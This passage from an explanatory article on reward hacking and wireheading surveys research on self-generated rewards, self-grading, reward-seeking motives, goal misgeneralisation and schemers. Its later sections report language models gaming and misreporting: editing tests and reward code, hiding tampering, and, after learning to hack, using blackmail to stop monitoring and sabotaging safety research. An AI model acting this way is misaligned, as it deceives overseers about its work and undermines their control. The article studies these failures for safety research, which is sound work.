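5. Adjust the model so that answers with positive advantages become more likely and those with negative advantages become less likely.

The last two steps are the core of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), an algorithm that developers also use when they have the true answers, so only the source of the reward is new.

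Suppose the model answers a question eight times and, for simplicity, the vote uses those same eight answers. Five of the answers are 12, which is wrong. The average reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484.

| Final answer | Samples | Advantage with majority vote | Advantage with the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (wrong) | 5 | +0.77 | −0.58 |
| 15 (right) | 2 | −1.29 | +1.73 |
| 9 (wrong) | 1 | −1.29 | −0.58 |

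Training strengthens the error and weakens the correct answer. If seven of the eight answers are later 12, the one that differs gets an advantage of −2.65. Once all eight are 12, every advantage is zero, and the question no longer provides a signal to correct the mistake.

### A proof that the vote becomes unanimous

In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) state as a general result that, under a majority-vote reward, the probability of the model's most probable answer to a question converges to 1 as training proceeds, so the model hacks the reward whenever that answer is wrong. They argue that each training step raises this probability, and a quantity that keeps rising but can't exceed 1 must converge.

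However, a rising probability can level off below 1, so the last step of the proof needs a further argument. The conclusion does hold in the simplest case, where the model has a separately adjustable probability for each answer to a single question and y* always wins the vote, because the push towards y* fades only as its probability nears 1. The proof doesn't guarantee the conclusion for a real model, which uses the same parameters for every question.

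The proof also assumes that the model's most probable answer always wins the vote. If the model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, the less likely answer wins about 21% of 15-sample majority votes. Training on votes with few samples therefore tends to move the model towards its leading answer, but can occasionally move it towards the other.

Although the proposition concerns the usual objective with a KL penalty, the proof leaves the penalty out. With a penalty of strength β and a fixed winner, the best policy multiplies the odds of the winning answer by e^(1/β). If β were 1, an answer with odds of 5 to 3 would rise in probability from 62.5% to about 82%, so a strong penalty prevents complete collapse. But Rahman and colleagues set β to 0.001, and Zhang and colleagues start it at 0.0001. Penalties this weak barely change the policy that training would end at, though they may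 still slow training.

### Why majority vote often works

The vote can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. If a model is right 60% of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise, a vote among 15 samples is right about 79% of the time. If its wrong answers vary, the right answer can win with much less than half the votes. Training then makes a model that is sometimes right usually right, at least on questions where the correct answer was already its most common one.

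The scores that Zhang and colleagues report are consistent with this. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems:

| Model | Before training | GRPO with true answers | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 47.0% | 51.8% | 51.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 63.6% | 67.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 76.4% | 78.2% | 78.2% |

All three models scored within a point as well when trained on the majority vote as when trained on the true answers. Zhang and colleagues also report that performance under majority vote collapses as training continues, so the table presumably shows results from before the collapse.

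Wrong majorities may also do less harm than the example with 12 and 15 suggests. In another experiment, Rahman and colleagues trained models on partly wrong answer keys. For a random share of the questions, they sampled 96 answers each and replaced the true answer with the model's most common wrong one, the kind of error a majority vote would make. With up to 30% of the key wrong, most models did about as well as with a clean key. Qwen models kept their gains in maths and science even at 70%. Llama models, and Qwen on unfamiliar graph problems, got worse once about 50% of the key was wrong.

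Counting correct rewards can give a misleading explanation of this tolerance. Suppose three of eight answers agree on a wrong answer and the other five are all different and also wrong. Majority vote gives those five a reward of 0, as scoring against the true answer would, so five of the eight rewards are correct. But scoring against the true answer would give all eight a reward of 0, and the model would learn nothing from the question. Majority vote instead gives the three matching wrong answers an advantage of +1.29.

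### The model that answered 0

Unlike a majority vote, the corrupted key never changed. A model can satisfy a fixed key only by learning what it contains. With a vote, the key depends on the model's own answers, so the model can also raise its reward by making those answers easier to agree on.

Zhang and colleagues warned that a model could exploit a majority-vote reward by answering 0 to every maths problem. Rahman and colleagues later observed almost exactly this when they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions. Training on the majority vote improved the model at first, but its performance collapsed after about 500 steps.

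Two answers from step 846 illustrate the collapse. On a question about preparing a sugar solution, the model's reasoning reached the correct mass of 68.4 grams. On a question about the maximum speed of a wheel, it reached the correct formula. In both cases the model then gave 0 as its final answer. All the sampled answers agreed, so each earned the full reward.

Zhang's proposition doesn't predict this behaviour, since it concerns one question at a time. A model that became unanimous on each question separately would have kept answering 68.4 if that was its most common answer. The model probably settles on one answer for everything because it uses the same parameters for every question. Doing so earns the same full reward as agreeing with itself on each question separately, and it may be easier to learn, because an update that makes 0 more likely on one question may also make it more likely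 on others. Once the model always answers 0, all the advantages are zero and the reward no longer changes its parameters.

The two sample answers also show that the model still had the scientific knowledge to work out the answer. But after training, the final line, which is the only part that affects the reward, no longer followed from its reasoning.

### Rewarding confidence

*Self-certainty* removes the vote as well and rewards the model for being confident in each word, or *token*, that it writes. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The reward is the average KL divergence between a uniform distribution U and the model's distribution p:

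$$r=\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{i=1}^{|o|}\mathrm{KL}\left(U\,\|\,p_i\right)$$

Here |o| is the length of the answer in tokens. With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give a reward of 0.43. Raising the first to 0.97 and lowering the others to 0.01 each increases the reward to 2.08, and probabilities of 0.997 and 0.001 increase it to 3.80. The reward has no upper limit and no term for correctness. It resembles the reward for low surprise, except that here the model writes the text it has to predict, so it can create the equivalent of a dark room by writing predictable text.

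Rahman and colleagues compared both rewards on 1,024 training questions:

| Model and subject | Majority vote | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Math, 1.5 billion, maths | Improved and stayed stable | Collapsed after about 200 steps |
| Qwen 2.5 Math, 1.5 billion, science | Improved | Collapsed |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion, science | Improved, then collapsed after about 500 steps | Collapsed |
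| Llama 3.2, 3 billion, maths | Got worse as its reward rose | Got worse as its reward rose |

Self-certainty failed in every setting, while majority vote succeeded for the model with extra training in mathematics. This may be because a unanimous vote produces no update, whereas confidence scores almost always differ slightly even when the answers agree. Dividing by their standard deviation turns these tiny differences into full-sized advantages, so training keeps rewarding higher confidence. Rahman and colleagues did not test this explanation.

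The researchers tested whether prior training could make majority vote work better as a reward. The Llama model's correct answers often came with reasoning that didn't support them, as judged by another language model. They therefore trained the base version of the model on worked solutions to 43,500 maths problems before applying the majority-vote reward. This produced modest gains, and larger ones when the model had first been trained on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Training on final solutions without the reasoning did not help under majority vote. Majority vote thus seems to amplify abilities the model already has.

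### Looking inside the reasoning

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, CoVo, also rewards the model for agreeing with itself, but it uses the reasoning steps as well as the final answer. After each step of an attempt, it measures the probability the model assigns to each final answer produced across its attempts. The *consistency* of an attempt is the fraction of steps at which its own final answer is the most probable. Its *volatility* is how far through the reasoning another answer was last the most probable.

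On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, correct attempts had an average consistency of 0.82 and incorrect ones 0.24. CoVo did about as well as GRPO with true answers, scoring 51.2%, 68.2% and 78.4% on MATH-500 for the three models above, but these scores are only slightly better than those of majority vote. A model that answered 0 to every question would have perfect consistency, because none of its attempts would reach a different final answer.

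CoVo adds a curiosity reward for tokens to which the model assigns low probability, partly to keep the answers varied. When Zhang and colleagues trained on the curiosity reward alone, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 75.8% to 69.5% for Llama and from 85.9% to 80.6% for the smaller Qwen model. Improbable text is easy to produce and need not contain any mathematics, so this looks like the noisy-TV problem, with the model generating the noise itself.

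### Letting the agent mark its own work

A still more direct form of self-generated reward lets the agent assign the score. Africa and Ting work out when this makes cheating the best policy. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that three conditions hold:

- One action, a_w, always produces an observed reward of 1.
- The agent can take this action in every state.
- Every honest action has an expected reward of at most r_task, which is less than 1.

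Taking a_w forever earns 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible return. Taking an honest action first and then acting as well as possible earns at most r_task + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\left(r_{\text{task}}+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)=1-r_{\text{task}}$$

If r_task is 0.8 and γ is 0.9, cheating earns 10 and starting honestly earns at most 9.8. The discount factor γ cancels out of the difference, so lowering it doesn't remove the incentive to cheat.

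Suppose a language model writes an answer y and then gives it a grade g, which serves as the reward. Giving a grade of 1 corresponds to a_w. The reward function takes the grade as input, so inflating it is a form of input tampering, even though the designers gave the model the means to do it.

Africa and Ting tested this on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Each model had to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. They trained for 500 rounds, cycling through 100 examples of a task, under three conditions:

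| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What sets the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | The true score |
| Honest | Yes | The true score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's grade |

The Honest and Selfgrade conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from what the grade controls.

In the Selfgrade condition, Llama's reward on summaries rose to about 0.95, while its true score was about 0.05. In the Control condition, both were about 0.20. Grade inflation, the average grade minus the average true score, reached about 0.92 on summaries and 0.20 on film reviews. Africa and Ting suggest that cheating is more attractive on ambiguous tasks, where honest work is less certain to be rewarded.

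Separating the grade from the reward helped but didn't make the grades accurate. In the Honest condition, inflation was still about 0.55 on summaries, though it was near zero or negative on the other two tasks. That condition didn't reward accurate grades, so training gave the model no incentive to correct inaccurate ones. Part of the 0.55 may also come from a mismatch of scales. The true score for summaries is ROUGE, which measures overlap with a reference summary, so a good summary that uses different words can score low. A model that gives such a summary 0.7 isn't clearly overconfident. The comparison between conditions is more reliable because both use the same scale.

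The formal result shows that a model earns more reward by inflating its grade than by grading honestly, but not that it will abandon the task, since a good answer and nonsense earn the same reward if both are graded 1. Mistral, the other model, inflated its grades on arithmetic but still got about 75% of the answers right. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat the task and the grade as two sources of reward that add together. But in the Selfgrade condition the grade was the only source of reward, so it seems more likely that Mistral stayed accurate because training didn't push it toward wrong answers.

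An agent that decides when its own task is complete has a similar incentive. Suppose the household robot receives a reward of 1 when it reports that the floor is clean, and cleaning takes ten steps. With γ = 0.9, an honest report is worth about 0.35 now, while an immediate false one is worth 1. Discounting matters here because a false report brings the reward forward. Checking some of the reports can reverse the incentive. If the owner checks a fraction q of them and subtracts c instead of giving the reward when a report is false, lying is worth 1 − q(1 + c). With c = 10, checking about 6% of reports makes honesty the better policy, provided the robot can't predict or influence the checks.

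Africa and Ting warn that separating the grade from the reward may not be enough for more capable models. A model that understood how developers use its grades might inflate them to influence the decision to deploy it, even if its reward did not depend on them. Their experiment was not designed to detect this.

### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

An agent can also agree with itself because it misidentifies the source of its actions. *Shaking the Foundations* (Ortega et al., 2021) describes this failure in sequence models, which learn to predict what comes next in a record of actions and observations. When such a model controls a robot, it predicts what the person in the recordings would do next, and the robot does it.

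Suppose the recordings come from an owner who knows whether the dustbin is in the kitchen or the hall, and who goes to the correct room 90% of the time. In the recordings, her choice is good evidence of where the bin is. The robot, acting alone, does not know where the bin is, so it picks a room at random, in this case the kitchen. If it then treats its own choice as though the owner had made it, it becomes 90% confident that the bin is there. If it picks the kitchen again, its confidence rises to about 99%, although it has not looked in either room.

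The mistake is to use the first of these probabilities instead of the second:

$$P(\theta\mid a)=\frac{P(a\mid\theta)\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}P(a\mid\theta')\,P(\theta')}\qquad\qquad P(\theta\mid \mathrm{do}(a))=P(\theta)$$

Here θ is the location of the bin and a is the action. The first formula applies when someone who knows θ chose the action. The second applies when the robot chose it without knowing θ, so the choice carries no information about θ. The robot should update its estimate of θ only from what it observes afterwards. Language models can also mistakenly treat their own output as evidence when they invent a detail and then continue as if it were established.

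This self-delusion is a false belief rather than a reward exploit, because the robot gains nothing from it. The robot would stop being misled about the bin if it learned to distinguish its own choices from the owner's. But a better understanding of the world would not stop a robot that earns reward for grading itself from inflating its grades, and might lead it to do so sooner.

Ortega and colleagues propose a different remedy for this problem, which is to train the model on its own attempts, with the expert supplying the right action at each point. The model can then learn that its own choices are not evidence of what the expert knows. In Africa and Ting's experiment, the model graded an answer it had just written. Some of the overconfidence that remained in the Honest condition could have come from treating that answer as evidence that the answer was correct, which changing the reward would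 not fix.

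## Do trained agents pursue the reward they were trained on?

A model that grades itself may not pursue a high grade, even though it would get the most reward by cheating. Most formal results about wireheading, including Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument, describe agents that choose actions because they expect reward. Reinforcement learning adjusts a network's parameters without directly instilling this motive, and the resulting policy may score well for other reasons. In 2022, Alex Turner argued that trained agents do not, in general, optimise reward.

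Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward over doing the task when it can't do both. The household robot would be one if it reliably chose to tape over its lens and score 1 rather than clean the floor and score 0.

### What a reward does to a policy

Turner's argument starts from the arithmetic of policy-gradient training. The simplest such method is REINFORCE, and *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) gives its objective for language models, which is to find the parameters θ that maximise the average reward R(x, y) for responses y to questions x. For the robot, x is the camera image and y is the action. The gradient of this average is

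$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

The training program samples an action, looks up its reward, and makes that action more likely in that situation by an amount proportional to the reward. The reward only sets the size of the change. The network doesn't receive the reward as an input or need to represent it.

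Suppose the robot sweeps because one part of its network detects crumbs and another part steers towards them. The update strengthens both parts. If the robot had swept because it expected a high score, the update would have strengthened that expectation too, but a reward doesn't automatically create thoughts about reward. (Turner later withdrew the stronger claim that rewards only reinforce computations that already exist.)

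The formula also shows why an agent that never tries an exploit never learns it. Suppose sweeping earns 0.7, taping over the lens earns 1, and the untrained robot uses the tape once in a million attempts. In 10,000 attempts, there is about a 1% chance that it ever uses the tape. If it never does, the reward of 1 never enters an update, and every sweep makes sweeping slightly more likely.

A single accident might not matter much either. If the robot has a separate adjustable preference for each action and a step size of 0.1, using the tape once raises the odds of using it again by only about 22%. In a neural network, where actions share parameters, the effect could be larger. Turner advises keeping the reward button away from an agent until the agent can predict what pressing it would do.

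This fits Metoyer's experiment, in which untrained agents already pressed the reset often enough for training to reinforce it.

### Why selection for reward may not produce a love of reward

Theorems guarantee that some learning algorithms converge to the policy with the highest reward, but Turner argues that real agents don't meet the theorems' conditions. One condition is that the algorithm takes account of every state and action, including those far from anything the agent has experienced. A robot that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself, and a person can live a whole life without trying cocaine, however rewarding it would be.

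Another objection is that training selects agents for high reward, so it should produce agents that want high reward. Turner answers that evolution selected organisms for passing on their genes, yet people don't generally aim to do this. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever accompanies it. If the robot earns reward exactly when the floor is clean, training favours a desire for clean floors just as strongly as a desire for reward.

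Turner also argues that a robot which already cares about clean floors would decline to press its own reward button once it understood the consequences. Pressing the button would reinforce pressing it, and the robot would turn into one that no longer cleans. The robot would be reasoning like a current-reward agent, although nobody had programmed it to.

Tomasik (2014) used the same reasoning to explain why people would refuse a machine that merely made them believe their families were happy. He called the argument speculative and noted that he had heard of real AI systems that wireheaded.

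The exploration argument seems the strongest of these, since it follows from the update rule. The self-preservation argument holds only if the robot acquires the right goal before it discovers the button, and is clever enough by then to foresee how the button would change it.

### Agents that plan, generalise or keep learning

Turner later specified that his argument was about *model-free* policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO, which train a policy directly, without an explicit world model for comparing plans. He accepts that AIXI, which plans for reward by definition, would wirehead, but doubts that any real training method produces agents like it.

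Planning weakens the argument about exploration. A robot that has learned its score depends on the camera image can work out that a picture of a clean floor would earn 1, even if it has never touched the tape. If it chooses whichever plan has the highest predicted reward, it will use the tape. Critics conclude that reward is the target for any agent that plans this way and predicts reward accurately, and they expect the most capable agents to do both. Some add that a model-free agent might behave similarly if it generalised well enough.

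Another reply is that training on many tasks could lead an agent to pursue reward. A robot trained only to clean floors can do well by caring about floors. If it also trains on solving mazes and writing sonnets, caring about floors helps with only one task, while "get reward" is one rule that fits all the training data. Turner accepts that such training could strengthen thoughts about reward. In 2025, he also acknowledged that he had overlooked the effect of pretraining. A language model has read about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning starts, so it may think about them early enough for training to reinforce those thoughts.

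An agent that keeps learning after deployment raises a different difficulty. The states an agent pursues, such as a clean kitchen, are distinct from the metric used to train it to pursue them, and an agent whose training has ended can keep pursuing those states without using the metric. An agent that is still learning has to decide when to stop doing what works and try something new, which requires a common scale for comparing the two options.

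Suppose the robot's present brush yields a reward of 0.7 a day. A new brush has a 20% chance of yielding 1 a day and an 80% chance of yielding 0.5. Trying it for a day loses 0.1 on average, but the option to keep it if it is better adds an expected 0.2 × 0.3 × 99, or about 5.9, over the following 99 days. The robot needs some estimate of reward to make this comparison.

This reply preserves much of Turner's conclusion, because a robot can use reward to compare brushes without wanting reward for its own sake. But this gives less protection than it seems to, because if the robot ever experiments with the tape, it will learn from the same metric to pursue a taped lens.

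### How a learned value can overrule the reward

Steven Byrnes examines agents that plan but still might not pursue reward. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), he considers an agent with a model of the world, a reward function and a learned *value function*, which estimates how much reward will follow from a plan. To judge a plan, the agent consults the value function. The reward function only scores what has already happened. A learning rule then corrects the value function by an amount proportional to the prediction error,

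$$\delta=r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$$

where V(s) is the value the agent gave to the state it was in, r is the reward it received, and V(s′) is the value of the state that followed.

The reward function and the value function can give different scores to a plan the agent has never carried out. Byrnes's example, like Hibbard's, is a person who refuses a highly addictive drug. The brain's reward function would score the drug highly, but the person's value function scores the plan of taking it as bad, and the value function determines what the person does. Some people even change their reward function to match their value function, for example by taking naltrexone for an opioid addiction.

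This independence is less reassuring for a designer, because an agent that refuses the drug might also edit its reward function to protect its existing desires. Any correction would come only after the edit, when it might be too late.

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes distinguishes a *weak* wireheading drive, which is a desire for more reward, all else being equal, from a *strong* one, in which the agent cares about nothing else. He thinks nearly everyone has the weak drive and almost nobody has the strong one. The order in which an agent learns its concepts partly determines which drive it develops, because the first concept that predicts the reward tends to keep the credit for it.

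A small calculation illustrates this "finders keepers" effect. Suppose the robot values each situation by adding two weights, one for "the floor is clean" and one for "my reward counter reads 1", and every clean floor earns a reward of 1. After each reward, the robot adjusts the weight of each concept present by a tenth of the prediction error.

| When it learns about the counter | Weight on clean floor | Weight on counter | Value of sweeping | Value of forging the counter |
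|---|---|---|---|---|
| After it has learned to value clean floors | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| From the beginning | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the first case, clean floors already predict the reward perfectly, so the prediction error is zero and the counter never gains weight. The robot therefore has no drive to forge it. In the second case, the robot has a weak wireheading drive. It prefers sweeping, but would forge the counter on a day when it couldn't sweep.

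The veto lasts only as long as the robot avoids experiencing the reward from a forged counter. If someone else forged the counter, the robot would receive an unpredicted reward of 1. After seven such rewards, the weight on the counter would have risen from 0 to about 0.52.

Byrnes therefore doesn't share all of Turner's optimism. If training continues long enough, the value function may match the reward function too well, including its errors, and the agent will exploit them. If training stops early, the agent may keep desires that the designers didn't intend. He also points out that if a reward function depends only on outward behaviour, a penalty for lying is indistinguishable from a penalty for getting caught, and he expects the agent to learn to avoid getting caught.

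His account, based on a theory of how the brain works, concerns a kind of AI that nobody has built yet. He doesn't claim the account settles whether a robot would seize its own reward button. In *Self-dialogue*, an imaginary debate he wrote in 2025, the pessimist expects an advanced agent to want either reward itself or control over the people who provide it.

### Learning the wrong goal from the right reward

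If an agent learns its goals from whatever accompanied reward in training, it can learn the wrong goal even when the reward function is correct. *Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent remains competent in a new environment but pursues a goal other than the one its reward function specified. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) first demonstrated this experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

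Researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it runs past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, apparently because it had learned to go right.

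Other tests separated different kinds of accidental goal:

- In one maze, the agent learned to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese moved, the agent still went to the corner.
- In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time.
- In a third, the agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When keys outnumbered chests two to one, the agent often collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

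The maze with the gem is less clearly a failure than the other cases. Neither the gem nor the red line is a yellow line, so the training reward doesn't determine which the agent should prefer. The designers would have to say whether they cared about colour or shape.

These failures are not reward hacking, because the agent's reward falls along with its usefulness when the coin moves. A more accurate reward function therefore wouldn't help, but placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. In the maze with cheese, however, the agent kept relying on position until the cheese could appear across quite a large area.

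Langosco and colleagues formally define goal misgeneralisation by comparing how well two explanations predict an agent's path. The first is that the agent is pursuing some reward function, and the second is that it is following a fixed rule with no particular goal. The goal has misgeneralised if the first explanation fits better but the agent earns little of the reward it was trained on. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the idea beyond reinforcement learning and requires that the agent be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting.

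Greater ability may make such a failure worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that an agent with a wrong goal can plan for it more effectively if it has a better model of the world.

The experiments support Turner's claim that selection for reward can produce an agent that pursues something else. They are weaker evidence about tampering, since none of these agents could tamper. The CoinRun agent collected the coin somewhat more often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so it hadn't learned to ignore the coin completely.

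### Which motives does training select for?

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. In the paper's experiments, reward-seeking increased during the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3. A reward-seeker may want reward for its own sake, or because a high score protects some other goal. Unlike Turner's definition, this one excludes an agent that reliably chooses reward without representing where it comes from.

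The *behavioural selection model*, which dates from late 2025, offers a way to think about which motives will survive training. As *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* explains, it treats a motive as a pattern in the agent's thinking and asks which patterns lead to actions that cause training to keep them. It identifies three main families:

- *Fitness-seekers* want to influence the agent's behaviour in deployment, or want something that leads closely to it, such as reward. Reward-seekers belong to this family.
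- *Schemers* want that influence as a means to some long-term goal, which could be almost anything.
- *Kludges* are collections of narrower motives, such as flattering the user or hard-coding the answers to tests, that together earn high reward in training.

At their best, all three produce the same behaviour in training, so the reward doesn't favour any of them, and which is more likely depends on other considerations. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that fitness-seekers and schemers both have the advantage of a single goal that applies everywhere. But a schemer also has to remember that high reward is only a means to its goal. If it never uses that knowledge in training, the knowledge may fade and leave a fitness-seeker.

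This hypothesis about how training shapes networks has little direct evidence so far. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* also acknowledges that the model omits how agents might change their own motives by reflecting on them, which could be the dominant influence.

*Physics of RL* (2026) uses a toy model to study when reward-seeking would spread. Let p be the probability that an agent reasons about reward in a given attempt. Let S be its average reward when it does, and L its average reward when it relies on skills specific to that task. Its expected reward is then

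$$J=pS+(1-p)L$$

Consider an agent that seeks reward with probability p and otherwise relies on local skills, with success rates S and L respectively. Policy-gradient training raises the log-odds of reward-seeking at a rate proportional to p(1 − p)(S − L), and the log-odds of success with local skills at a rate proportional to (1 − p)L(1 − L). If p is 0.001, S is 0.6, L is 0.2, and both are equally easy to learn, the first rate is about 0.0004 and the second is about 0.16. The log-odds of success with local skills therefore rise about 400 times as fast, so local skills can become more successful than reward-seeking before reward-seeking becomes common.

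Now suppose the agent trains on 1,000 similar tasks. If reward-seeking learned on one task transfers fully to the others but local skills don't transfer at all, the first rate becomes about 0.4 and the second stays at 0.16, so reward-seeking now has the advantage. The less often the agent reasons about reward at the start, the more varied its training has to be for reward-seeking to gain this advantage.

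The result depends heavily on the assumption about transfer. One commenter noted that arithmetic also helps with many tasks but isn't reward-seeking. The model doesn't account for the resources used in reasoning about reward, and nobody has yet tested it against a real training run.

If the assumption is roughly right, though, varying the coin's position stops an agent from learning to go right, because going right no longer reliably earns reward. It doesn't discourage the agent from seeking reward, because that works wherever the coin is. Højmark and colleagues make the more general point that a reward-seeker that correctly predicts what the grader will reward does nothing that training would penalise.

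### What would each agent do with access to its reward?

Redwood Research proposes an *honest test*. Developers truthfully offer an agent full control over its training process inside an isolated container, then see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. The table lists the predicted result for each kind of agent.

| Kind of agent | Likely response |
|---|---|
| Pursues clean floors, as Turner expects | Declines, if it understands that tampering would stop it from caring about floors |
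| Plans for the highest predicted reward, as Turner's critics expect | Tampers, even if it has never done so before |
| Follows a learned value function, as Byrnes expects | Depends on whether it has learned to value the reward signal, and how much |
| Has a misgeneralised goal | Tampers only if this helps it reach that goal |
| Has a kludge of narrower motives | Repeats tricks that worked in training, but is unlikely to invent a new one |
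| Seeks reward on the current episode | Tampers, even if developers will retrain it afterwards |
| Seeks influence in deployment | Declines, so that developers will deploy it |
| Schemes for a long-term goal | Declines, unless tampering would help it gain power |

In *Why focus on schemers in particular?*, Carlsmith also expects agents that seek reward on the episode (all the actions that share a reward) to try to seize control of the reward process. The danger depends partly on how long they think the episode lasts. A robot that expects its reward in five minutes has little time to overpower anyone, but one that treats its whole deployment as a single episode has more reason to secure its reward against interference.

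An agent might also care about only part of an episode's reward. Basic policy-gradient methods often strengthen an action in proportion to its return, which counts only the rewards that follow it. Suppose that at step 5 the robot could give up a reward of 1 to add 10 to the reward it had already received at step 2. It would do so if it wanted the highest total for the episode, but not if it wanted the highest return for its current action. When all the reward comes at the end, as is common for language models, the two kinds of agent behave identically. Redwood Research suggests that the second kind may be less dangerous, because it is hard to take over anything with a single action.

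In an honest test, tampering is clearer evidence than refusal, because an agent that cares about the task, an agent that wants to be deployed and a schemer may all refuse. A reward-seeker may also refuse if it suspects that the developers will interrupt the test and train against whatever it does. Training on the results would make refusals even harder to interpret, because penalising every agent that took the offer could produce agents that no longer believe such offers, or that care more about staying in use than about reward.

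## What have language models done when their reward could be gamed?

A language model can get access to its reward without a developer offering it. When it writes code, a set of tests usually decides its score, and the tests are often files that it can read and sometimes edit. Models have cheated in such settings many times, but it is harder to say why. A model that cheats may be trying to get a high score, repeating a habit from training, or misunderstanding what the user wanted.

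### From flattery to the reward code

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues trained language models on a curriculum of tasks with increasingly serious opportunities to cheat, from flattery to editing the code that computed their own reward. Ozer, Erenay and Berber report in *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026) that the models tampered with their reward in 45 of 32,768 trials and tried to hide it in seven of those.

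Editing the reward code is function tampering, so this is wireheading in the strict sense. But Denison and colleagues designed the curriculum to produce it, so the rate is a poor guide to how often it would happen in ordinary training. The rate is also far too low for a reward optimiser in Turner's sense, which would reliably choose reward over the task. Most of the cases could equally be explained by a habit of cheating that occasionally extends to a new opportunity. The seven attempts at concealment fit that explanation less well, since a model that hides an edit seems to expect someone to object to it.

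### Hacks that spread to other behaviour

MacDiarmid and colleagues (November 2025) studied models that learned to hack in production coding environments, where weak tests let them earn reward without solving the problem. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), these models also began to misbehave in unrelated ways, cooperating with malicious people, reasoning about harmful goals and sabotaging safety research. Ozer and colleagues report a 12% rate of attempted sabotage in one evaluation.

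MacDiarmid and colleagues then changed the prompt used in training so that it described reward hacking as acceptable. The models still learned to hack, but the misbehaviour did not spread. This method is called *inoculation prompting*.

Jose and Stastny reproduced both findings by training Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests. The model could pass by ending the program before any test ran, which resembles taping over the robot's lens. It could also recognise the test inputs and return the expected outputs, which is gaming. The prompt hinted at these exploits, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would have found them unaided. By the end of training, the models that had learned to hack did so almost every time.

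The researchers then gave the models opportunities for misconduct that had nothing to do with passing tests. In one scenario, a model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a monitoring system. In another, it could frame a colleague for a compliance violation to gain a larger role. Misconduct increased only in models that had learned to hack. With the inoculation prompt, models hacked but behaved about as well as those that had never learned to.

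The prompt did not change how much reward a hack earned, so it should have made little difference if the misconduct had spread because training taught the models to pursue reward. A better explanation is that the models already associated reward hacking with bad behaviour in general, so reinforcing hacking also reinforced other bad behaviour, and that permission to hack weakens this association.

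Jose and Stastny also tried to give a model this permission in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults. The model adopted this view and defended it in debate. Yet after it learned to hack, it scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misconduct across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the link between hacking and misconduct instead of breaking it. A model's stated opinion of reward hacking is therefore weak evidence of how training on hacks will affect it.

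The benefit of inoculation prompting is also uncertain. Jose and Stastny tested one model in one environment, and they note that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute who ran a replication found no measurable benefit in the models they tested.

### Tests that contradict the instructions

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) introduced the idea of using wrong tests to detect cheating. They took two established coding benchmarks, one of short problems and one of repairs to real software, and altered the tests to contradict the written specification. If the correct output was 4, for example, a test might require 5. They told the models to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so a model could pass only by breaking an instruction.

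GPT-5 passed 76% of the repair tasks in which one expected value was wrong, but only 2.9% of the equivalent short problems. The models used four main strategies:

| Strategy | Effect on the score | Kind of reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the tests | Changes the rule that computes the score | Function tampering |
| Redefine what "equal" means | Makes the test accept any answer | Function tampering |
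| Count how often the test calls the program | Lets the program give different answers to the same input | Gaming |
| Recognise the test input | Lets the program return the wrong answer that the test requires | Gaming |

On repair tasks with two contradictory tests, GPT-5 and o3 used all four strategies, each in more than 14% of their cheating attempts. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their cheating attempts. Making the tests read-only stopped the editing but left the other strategies available. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero, but the models did worse on the original, solvable tasks.

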